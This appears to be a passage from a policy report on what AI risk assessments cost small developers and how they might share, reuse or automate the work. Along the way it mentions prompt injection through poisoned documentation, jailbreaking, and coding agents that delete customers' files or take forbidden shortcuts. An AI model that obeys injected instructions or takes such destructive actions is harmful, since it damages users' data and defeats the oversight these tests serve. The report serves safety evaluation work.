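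The numbers in the rule are guesses, and for the gravest harms they are very rough. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that for global catastrophes, a probability far below 1% can still mean a large expected harm, so the size of the harm and a reasoned case that it could happen matter more than a precise estimate. This is a good argument against ignoring such harms, but it could also justify almost any budget, since one can always imagine a larger disaster. Asking whether the assessment could change the decision helps to limit the budget, because a 12-week study that can't distinguish a 1 in 10,000 risk from a 1 in a million risk probably won't change much.

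Even with perfect estimates, a firm that counts only its own losses would usually stop assessing too early, because most of the harm falls on other people. The owners of a company worth €5 million generally can't lose more than that, so an assessment with a 2% chance of changing the decision is worth at most €100,000 to them. They would turn down the €400,000 assessment even if it might prevent €20 billion of harm to others, and would consider it only if the chance of changing the decision reached 8%.

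A company worth €5 billion has much more to lose, so it has a stronger financial reason to assess the same model, provided courts would make it pay for the damage. The small firm is therefore short of both money and incentive. Some founders will spend more than the formula suggests because they don't want to hurt anyone, or because one bad incident would drive away their customers. Counting on this would be unwise, and Wisakanto and colleagues consider it crucial that assessors' incentives be independent. *Frontier AI Auditing*'s reasoning about cutting corners also implies that a small firm with a dangerous model needs a more thorough audit than its size would suggest.

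### Choosing before anyone knows the risk

One objection to all these procedures is that a firm can't know how deep to go until it knows how dangerous its system is, which is what the assessment is meant to find out. The problem is especially clear in the workbook, because assessors have to select a level before they write their first scenario. If they think the system is harmless, they will choose a shallow level, and the assessment may then turn up no evidence that they are wrong.

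Cautious screening helps with part of this. A firm doesn't need to know the exact risk to see that its agent holds customers' passwords, or that its model scores close to the best on hacking tests. If it treats every doubtful case as the more dangerous one, its mistakes will mostly waste money rather than reduce safety. It can also deepen the assessment in steps. A team that has finished AML-010 can add interactions or rate some aspects separately, and the scenarios it has already written remain useful. The log's notes on critical assumptions show where further work might matter.

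But the rule about choosing the higher rating helps only when assessors know they are unsure. Someone who has never heard of attackers hiding instructions in documentation will confidently rate that risk low, and a second officer with the same background will agree, so the rule won't apply.

For this reason, any mandatory minimum should cover many kinds of harm, even if only briefly. AML-008 would be a poor minimum, because a team that picks its own focused range will probably pick the dangers it already knows. A better one might ask two people to spend an hour each on one scenario for each of the ten groups, run the public benchmarks once, and list everything the product can access. At an illustrative $100 an hour, the 20 hours would cost $2,000, and the benchmarks would cost about $800 at the median price given earlier. The firm should also show the result to somebody outside its field,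 who might ask about a danger that seems too strange or too obvious to the engineers.

The decision rule supports a minimum assessment of this size. If an assessment costs $2,800 and has a 2% chance of changing the decision, it breaks even when the changed decision would avoid $140,000 of harm. Only a very limited product would have less potential harm than that.

There seems to be no published estimate of how often such screens miss a serious risk. A regulator could estimate this by fully assessing a random sample of products that had passed the screen. If it assessed 60 and found no serious risk in any of them, the share of passed products with a serious risk would probably be below 5%, by the same rule of thumb that applies to clean test results. At €400,000 per assessment, this would cost €24 million. A government could afford that, but it is beyond any small developer's budget, so for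 now firms have to rely on screens without knowing their error rates.

The objection is therefore still serious for dangers nobody has thought of. It is much weaker against screening for known dangers, and it isn't a reason to prefer the alternatives. If every firm had to do the deepest assessment, most of the small ones would close or ignore the rule. Letting firms choose their own depth would lead those with the least to lose to choose the shallowest.

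### Three small developers

The procedure gives different answers for the three kinds of smaller developer described at the beginning.

The firm whose weak model only completes lines of code should do the minimum and usually stop there. The model would score low on general capability, and it has no tools or passwords. AML-010 would take another 480 hours, or $48,000 at $100 an hour. If that work had a 2% chance of changing the firm's decision, the change would have to avoid an expected $2.4 million of harm to justify the expense, which is hard to imagine for a product like this. The model might still get a medium rating under the Australian pilot's matrix, because it could possibly write insecure code, but a few more hours on that scenario would be a sensible response. If a hospital wanted to use the model for its dosing software, the firm would have to assess that use properly or refuse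 the sale, because the field is high-risk.

The start-up with a highly capable model fails the screen immediately. It earns only $5 million a year but has spent $1.5 billion on AI development, so it can pay for much more than the minimum. Suppose it chooses AML-220 and an AAL-2 audit and delays its launch by 12 weeks:

- AML-220, at $100 an hour: $623,000
- AAL-2 audit, at the low end of the published estimate: $1 million
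- 12 weeks of lost revenue: about $1.15 million

The total cost is about $2.8 million. At that price, an assessment with a 5% chance of changing the decision breaks even if the change would avoid about $55 million of expected harm.

To compare that with a disaster, the firm has to put a dollar value on deaths. The three lowest levels of the workbook's severity scale imply about $10 million per death. The fourth pairs 40,000 deaths with $40 billion, or only $1 million per death, which looks like a mistake for $400 billion. At $10 million per death, a 1 in 7,000 chance of a disaster that kills 40,000 people would be enough to justify the whole $2.8 million, if the changed decision would prevent the disaster.

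Nobody can say with confidence whether the chance is above or below 1 in 7,000. For a model that may be among the most capable in the world, that uncertainty is a reason to pay. The case is even stronger if the start-up plans to release open weights, because it couldn't take them back. It should begin with AML-120, since a serious finding there could stop the release before the firm had paid for the rest.

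The coding-agent firm, which builds on another company's model, also fails the screen, because its agent can run commands and holds customers' keys. It should do AML-120 and focus mainly on the tools, permissions and filter it added. If the supplier shares no test results, the firm has to record the model's general abilities as unknown and choose the higher ratings.

How much further the firm should go depends on its customers. With the better filter, the poisoned documentation scenario had a probability of 0.00012 a year. For an ordinary customer that could lose $10 million, the average loss is $1,200 a year, which would hardly pay for a day of extra work. For the payment network that could lose $7 billion, it is $840,000 a year. If four specialists who attack the agent for two weeks have a 10% chance of finding something that would change the decision, their work is worth $84,000. They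 would cost $64,000 by the earlier illustration, so the firm should hire them if the delay costs less than $20,000.

The firm would reach a different conclusion if it counted only its own losses. If the company is worth $5 million, its average loss from this scenario is only $600 a year, and the specialists' work would be worth $60 to its owners. The payment network could lose far more, so it has good reason to demand the test as a condition of the contract, or to pay for it. The firm could also offer the network a version of the agent that never holds its keys, which would remove most of the risk and leave the specialists much less to test.

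## Lowering the cost by sharing, reusing and automating

When the coding-agent firm starts its assessment, its supplier has already tested the model that the agent uses, and other firms with similar products have probably considered the same attacks. Using their work can cost far less than starting from scratch, as long as the evidence applies to the firm's own product.

### Inheriting a supplier's assessment

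The firm can mark the scenarios on its list that depend only on the supplier's model, such as one in which a customer asks the agent how to make a poison. As an illustration, suppose 12 of its 30 scenarios are of this kind. At the earlier rate of 16 hours per scenario, these 12 would take 192 hours. If the supplier has published good evidence on all of them, the firm might need two hours for each to read it and check that it applies. This would save 168 of the firm's 480 hours, or about a third.

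The firm can rely more on the supplier's finding that a model has a dangerous capability than on a finding that it lacks one, because the firm may have added what was missing. If the supplier found that its model can write working attack code, for example, the firm should assume that its agent can too. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code, requires developers to update their risk report if further training, additional tools or more computing power per answer materially changes what a model can do. A firm that builds on someone else's model can make all three changes without the supplier noticing.

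Evidence about safeguards is even easier to invalidate. If the firm replaces the supplier's filter with its own, the supplier's tests of the old filter no longer help. Fine-tuning can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, even if the firm only wanted it to write better code. The Code lists both fine-tuning and jailbreaking as attacks that safeguards may have to withstand.

Ndzomga's experiment on eight public benchmarks suggests how much the scaffold, the software around the model, can matter. It used agents' results on some of a benchmark's tasks to predict their scores on the whole benchmark. With the best method for each benchmark, the predictions explained 90% of the variation in scores when the formula was fitted to results from all the other agents, but only 65% when it was fitted to results from agents with other scaffolds. On one web-browsing benchmark, the predictions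 for unfamiliar scaffolds were less accurate than predicting the average score for every agent.

The experiment measured skill rather than safety, but many safety findings depend on a skill score. Even if the supplier's model solved only 5% of a set of hacking tasks in the supplier's scaffold, the coding agent might solve far more of them with its own tools. The firm can check by rerunning a sample of the tasks on the finished agent.

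The firm should also tell the supplier how it uses the model. Developers that follow the Code have to test their models with scaffolding and tools like those they expect customers to use, including integrations the developers already know about, so a one-page description of the coding agent might make the supplier's next results more useful. The firm also needs to know when the supplier changes the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* mentions an early tool for this, stampr-AI, which checks a model's "fingerprint" through its API.

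### The Code's allowance for similar models

The Code has a formal version of inheritance for models above the EU's systemic-risk threshold. A developer may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, one risk at a time. A model could therefore qualify for cyber offence but not for biological weapons. Appendix 2 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web edition of the same text, sets three conditions for the new model:

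- After looking for risks, the developer does not reasonably foresee any "materially different systemic risk scenario".
- Its scores on light benchmarks of general and risk-specific abilities are "all lower than or equal to (within a negligible margin of error)" the reference model's scores.
- There are "no known differences in the model's capabilities, propensities, and safety mitigations" that could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk, and no other reasonable grounds to expect one.

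The developer may ignore minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk, but it must leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement errors and anything it doesn't know about the reference model.

The reference model must also meet three conditions. It must either have been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 or have gone through the full process, with an acceptable result and a report to the AI Office. The developer must have "sufficient visibility" into its design, abilities and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a developer's own models, and for other models if the developer has the parameters and everything else it would need for a full assessment. Finally, there must be no other reasonable grounds to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

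A model that qualifies doesn't need independent outside evaluators for that risk. The Future Society estimated that one round of outside evaluation would cost about €92,000, so the saving could be substantial for a small firm. If the model qualifies for every risk the developer has identified, the developer also doesn't have to publish a summary of the model's report or make the six-monthly report updates that its most capable models otherwise need. The developer still has to look for risks, run the light benchmarks and document its reasons.

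The allowance won't help the start-up in the earlier examples if its new model is more capable than any model available for comparison. It is more useful for a developer's second or third model, such as a cheaper version that is no more capable than the first. A small developer could in principle use another company's open-weight model as the reference, but the parameters aren't enough if that company never explained how it trained the model or tested its safeguards.

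Under these conditions, a model released before July 2025 can serve as a reference even if it never had a full assessment. The requirement of "no known differences" is also easier to meet for developers that haven't looked hard for any. The Code's conditions therefore fall short of proof, although the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), which compares eight AI companies, describes the exemption as being for a model "already proven comparably safe".

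A developer that compares each model only with the one before it could also miss small gains that add up. Ten successive gains of 2% would make the last model 22% better than the first. Comparing every new model with the original reference would show the total gain.

A small firm should keep some money in reserve even if its model qualifies. If the reference model loses its status, perhaps because someone discovers a serious danger in it, the firm has six months to find another reference or do all the work it skipped. Every other developer that relied on the same model might be looking for an assessor at the same time.

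### Sharing scenarios, software and testers

Firms with similar products can write their common scenarios together. Suppose ten firms sell coding agents, and 20 of each firm's 30 scenarios are much the same. Each firm's bill might then look like this:

| Work | Alone | Shared among ten firms |
|---|---|---|
| 20 common scenarios | 320 hours | 32 hours |
| Adapting them to the product | – | 80 hours |
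| 10 scenarios of its own | 160 hours | 160 hours |
| Total | 480 hours | 272 hours |

The estimate allows four hours to adapt each shared scenario. Firms that skip this step will end up with the pasted scenarios that reviewers should look out for. Even with careful sharing, all ten firms will miss any route to harm that the group misses. Each firm could reduce this risk by writing its own scenarios before it reads the shared ones.

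Some free materials already exist. The Code lists 37 possible sources of systemic risk, such as the ability to evade human oversight, access to tools and the number of business users. Any firm, including one the law doesn't cover, can use the list as a set of prompts. METR's *Safety Security Framework* (2025) is a public-domain template for a developer's safety policy. It has example wording, blanks to fill in and a section on similarly safe models. But the template may not fully match the Code, and someone in the firm still has to decide which risks are acceptable.

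Inspect, the open-source test software from the UK AI Security Institute, can run an agent through a set of tasks, give it tools, score the results and keep a log. A firm that would otherwise spend 100 hours building such a system might save $7,500 at the earlier rate of $75 an hour. It would still have to pay the API fees and write tests for its own product, which cost $22,500 in the earlier example.

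Small firms can also use public benchmarks. Christoph mentions AILuminate, a standardised safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons that covers 12 hazard categories. A benchmark like this lets a firm compare its model with others, but it doesn't test the firm's own product. Public agent benchmarks also often have the kinds of faults described earlier. Ndzomga cites a study that found such faults in seven of ten widely used ones.

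Public institutes could save a small developer the most money, because they have specialists that it could never employ. The UK institute reports more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*. But the paper estimates that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI. Assessors choose projects based partly on how dangerous a system might be and how much they would learn. The start-up with a highly capable model has a chance of getting their attention, especially if it offers them unusually deep access, while the firm with the weak code-completion model has almost no chance but probably doesn't need their help.

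Small and medium-sized developers that follow the Code may also ask the EU's AI Office for help with outside evaluation. The office "may provide support or resources" but doesn't have to. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter assumed that its duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the compute threshold within a few years, and supported expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. Without more staff, the office could hardly help many small firms at once.

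If a developer searches early, for example by keeping a public call open for 20 business days, and still can't find a qualified evaluator, the Code lets it go ahead without one. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. The Code doesn't cover cases where a developer finds a qualified evaluator but can't afford the fee.

Developers that sell in several countries could also save money by reusing one set of results. Christoph proposes a standard summary that would list which version of the model the evaluators tested, what access they had, how they drew out its abilities, which statistics they used and which hazards they covered. A regulator in Tokyo could then decide whether a test done for the EU was good enough, without ordering another. This would only work if regulators agreed on what the summary should contain. They would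 also need to be free to ask for more, because otherwise a model could enter every market on the basis of one bad evaluation.

### Running fewer and shorter tests

A developer can also run fewer of the tests it already has. Ndzomga's method keeps only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved. A task that nearly all agents pass, or nearly all fail, does little to separate good agents from bad ones. In a simple statistical model, the information from a task is p(1 − p), where p is the chance that an agent passes. This is 0.25 when p is 50%, but only about 0.01 when p is 99%.

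Shi and colleagues shorten each test instead. Their system, EarlyEval, uses past runs to train two small programs, one to predict success and one to predict failure. After every step of a new run, the programs use signals such as repeated actions, error messages and the time since the last edit. If either program's confidence is high enough, the system stops the run and records the predicted result. In one example, an agent fixed a software bug at step 23 and spent the remaining 22 steps checking its work, so stopping at step 23 would have given the same result at about half the cost.

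| | Fewer tasks (Ndzomga) | Shorter runs (Shi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Tested on | Eight benchmarks, one of them unsuitable | Three benchmarks, more than 21,000 runs |
| Reduction | 44% to 70% of tasks | 26% of steps on SWE-bench Verified |
| Effect on ranking | Average correlation with the full ranking of 0.93 to 0.95 | Correlation of 0.99 on SWE-bench Verified |
| Effect on scores | Predictions much less reliable with new scaffolds | Average change of 1.1 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified |
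| Past data needed | Full runs of 5 to 15 agents | A large set of completed runs with known results |

For the six benchmarks with both suitable tasks and known prices, Ndzomga's method would cut the median cost of testing one agent from $723 to about $276. On SWE-bench Verified, EarlyEval used 33% fewer input tokens and 29% fewer output tokens. One pass of that benchmark costs $715 to $935, so the saving might be between $200 and $300. Developers can save more by stopping runs at lower confidence. The most aggressive setting removed 63% of the steps, but changed agents' success rates by an average of 4.1 points.

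Neither method suits every test. One science benchmark had only four medium-difficulty tasks out of 65, so Ndzomga left it out of the main results. EarlyEval was worse at recognising success on other benchmarks. On a set of command-line tasks with unfamiliar scaffolds, 31% of the runs it stopped and counted as successes would have failed. A firm's newly written tests have no past results, so neither method can help with them at first.

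Ndzomga considers the smaller test sets inappropriate for claims about an agent's absolute ability, and Shi and colleagues recommend complete runs for final scores. A developer can therefore use the shortcuts on early versions and run the full tests before release. But testing early versions may be only a small part of the total cost. In the cheaper $27,200 testing plan from earlier, the two early versions needed only four passes through the benchmarks. Using fewer tasks in those passes would save about $1,800, or less than 7%.

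A correct ranking doesn't show whether any of the agents is safe, which is the bigger problem for a risk assessment. Two agents can keep their places on a leaderboard while both occasionally delete customers' files. A smaller test is also less likely to catch these deletions. Suppose an agent deletes files in 1 of every 200 tasks. With 300 tasks, the firm has a 78% chance of seeing this at least once. Cutting the tasks by 63%, to 111, lowers the chance to 43%.

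This calculation assumes that the firm drops tasks at random. Ndzomga's filter would do worse than that. If 99% of agents pass a task because they leave the files alone, the filter removes the task for being too easy. It would also remove a hacking task that almost no agent can solve, even though an assessor most needs to know about the first agent that solves it.

Early stopping has a similar flaw. Once the agent has fixed the bug, the remaining steps hardly affect its skill score. But it might delete the customer's test database at step 40 while tidying up, and a test that ended at step 23 would miss this. An agent that keeps failing may also be more likely to try a forbidden shortcut, and the failure program is trained to stop those runs. A firm should let its safety tests run to the end and use these methods only to measure skill.

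### Letting models do part of the work

Language models can draft scenarios in minutes, but there seems to be little published evidence on how many serious ones they miss. A firm can roughly check this by having its team and a model write lists separately. Suppose the team finds 20 scenarios, the model finds 30, and 10 are on both lists. The model has found half of the team's scenarios. If its 30 are also half of all scenarios, there are about 60 in total, and the two lists together contain only 40.

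The true number is probably higher, because the calculation assumes that the two lists are independent, but people and models both tend to think of well-known dangers first. The check also gives a trivial scenario the same weight as a catastrophic one. It is still a useful warning that the first long list isn't complete, and it takes the firm a few hours.

Automated red teaming is cheap to repeat once somebody has designed the attacks, although people still had to check some of the results in the Risky-Bench tests. A program that tries 1,000 variations of a known trick can measure how well a filter stops that trick, but the firm may learn very little about whether the filter would stop a criminal who uses a different method.

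Grading is probably the easiest of these jobs to measure, because a firm can compare a model's judgements with the correct answers. Shi and colleagues tested a small language model's ability to judge whether a coding agent would succeed. The model was right in 90.7% of the runs it stopped, compared with 95% for their simpler prediction programs. It also stopped fewer runs and cost more to use, because it had to reread the record after every step. This test was harder than ordinary grading because the model saw only part of each run, and a larger model might have done better. Still, the result is a good reason to try simple software before paying for a language model.

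An error rate of 5% or 10% matters more when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a firm has 1,000 logs, and the agent did something dangerous in five of them. A model catches 90% of the dangerous logs and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. It would flag about 54 logs, and only four or five of those would be dangerous. A person who spent five minutes on each log could read the flagged ones in four and a half hours, compared with 83 hours for all 1,000.

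The firm would save almost 95% of the reading time, but there is a 41% chance that the model would miss at least one of the five dangerous logs. If someone then read a random 100 of the logs that the model passed, they would have about a 1 in 10 chance of finding any given dangerous log it missed. The firm can therefore use the model to decide what people should read first, but it shouldn't treat the other logs as safe. As with simulated experts, errors will be harder to notice if the grader and the agent use the same model.

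### Who pays for the rest

Someone still has to pay for the work that a firm can't borrow or automate. Governments could subsidise it with grants, or by having public institutes test small developers' models for free. A subsidy is easiest to justify when a firm has a dangerous model and little money, because the testing mostly protects people other than the firm's owners. But if the firm can choose how to spend a grant, it may buy a test that is likely to make its model look safe. The government could prevent this by choosing the assessor and the main questions itself.

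Large developers could pay for audits through a levy. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that even a small levy could support a much larger supply of auditors. For example, a levy of 0.01% on companies with a combined annual revenue of $100 billion would raise $10 million a year. That would pay for 16 to 33 of the lightest audits, at $300,000 to $600,000 each.

The large companies would object to paying for their competitors' audits. One reply is that smaller developers often build on the large companies' models or learn from them, so part of the risk began with the large companies. The shortage of assessors is a more serious problem. If only a few hundred people can do the work, $10 million in new funding might mostly raise their fees, so it would be sensible to spend some of the first years' money on training more assessors.

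Customers could also pool their money. If ten banks wanted to use the coding agent, each could pay $30,000 towards a $300,000 audit and read the same report. They would want an honest audit because the agent would hold their own keys. They would have less reason to pay for research into harm to other people, such as whether a criminal could use the agent to attack a hospital.

*Frontier AI Auditing* gives particular attention to having insurers or regulators pay for audits. Insurers lose money if they underestimate a risk, so they have a strong reason to want accurate audits. But an insurer that covers a firm for up to $5 million has no direct financial reason to care whether a disaster would cost $10 million or $10 billion. Its incentive is capped at about the same level as that of the owners of a company worth $5 million. A regulator that ran a common fund could consider the harm to everyone,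 though it would need enough expertise to tell good assessors from bad ones.

For now, the money comes from philanthropy and from fees paid by the companies being assessed. These fees are simple to arrange, and the developer that creates the risk bears the cost. But an assessor who finds serious problems may lose the client. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that competition for such contracts could lead to "rubber stamping", as it says happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. An assessor deciding whether three odd results are a warning or a coincidence may unconsciously lean towards the answer the client would prefer.

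Small developers may exert less of this pressure than large ones, because losing one small client matters less to an assessor. But an assessor with dozens of small clients could still lose many of them if it got a reputation for being strict. Small firms also have more reason to look for the cheapest audit, which may be the least thorough.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes requiring auditors to disclose their financial ties to the companies they assess, and requiring people who move between auditing and the AI industry to wait before starting their new job. It also proposes standard contract terms that would make it harder for companies to shop around for a favourable auditor, and a non-profit body to oversee auditors, with the power to withdraw their accreditation. It doesn't recommend any one way of paying auditors, because there is little evidence on which works best.

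A small firm can make its own audit more credible before these reforms happen. It can pay the full fee in advance, so that the assessor doesn't risk losing it by delivering bad news. It can also agree in the contract to let the assessor publish the conclusions without the firm's approval, after removing customers' secrets and any details that would help an attacker. Neither step adds much to the cost of an ordinary audit, but the assessor might still hope to please the firm and be hired again. The firm could remove most of that incentive by agreeing from the start to use a different assessor next time, although the new one would have to spend some paid hours learning how the agent works.
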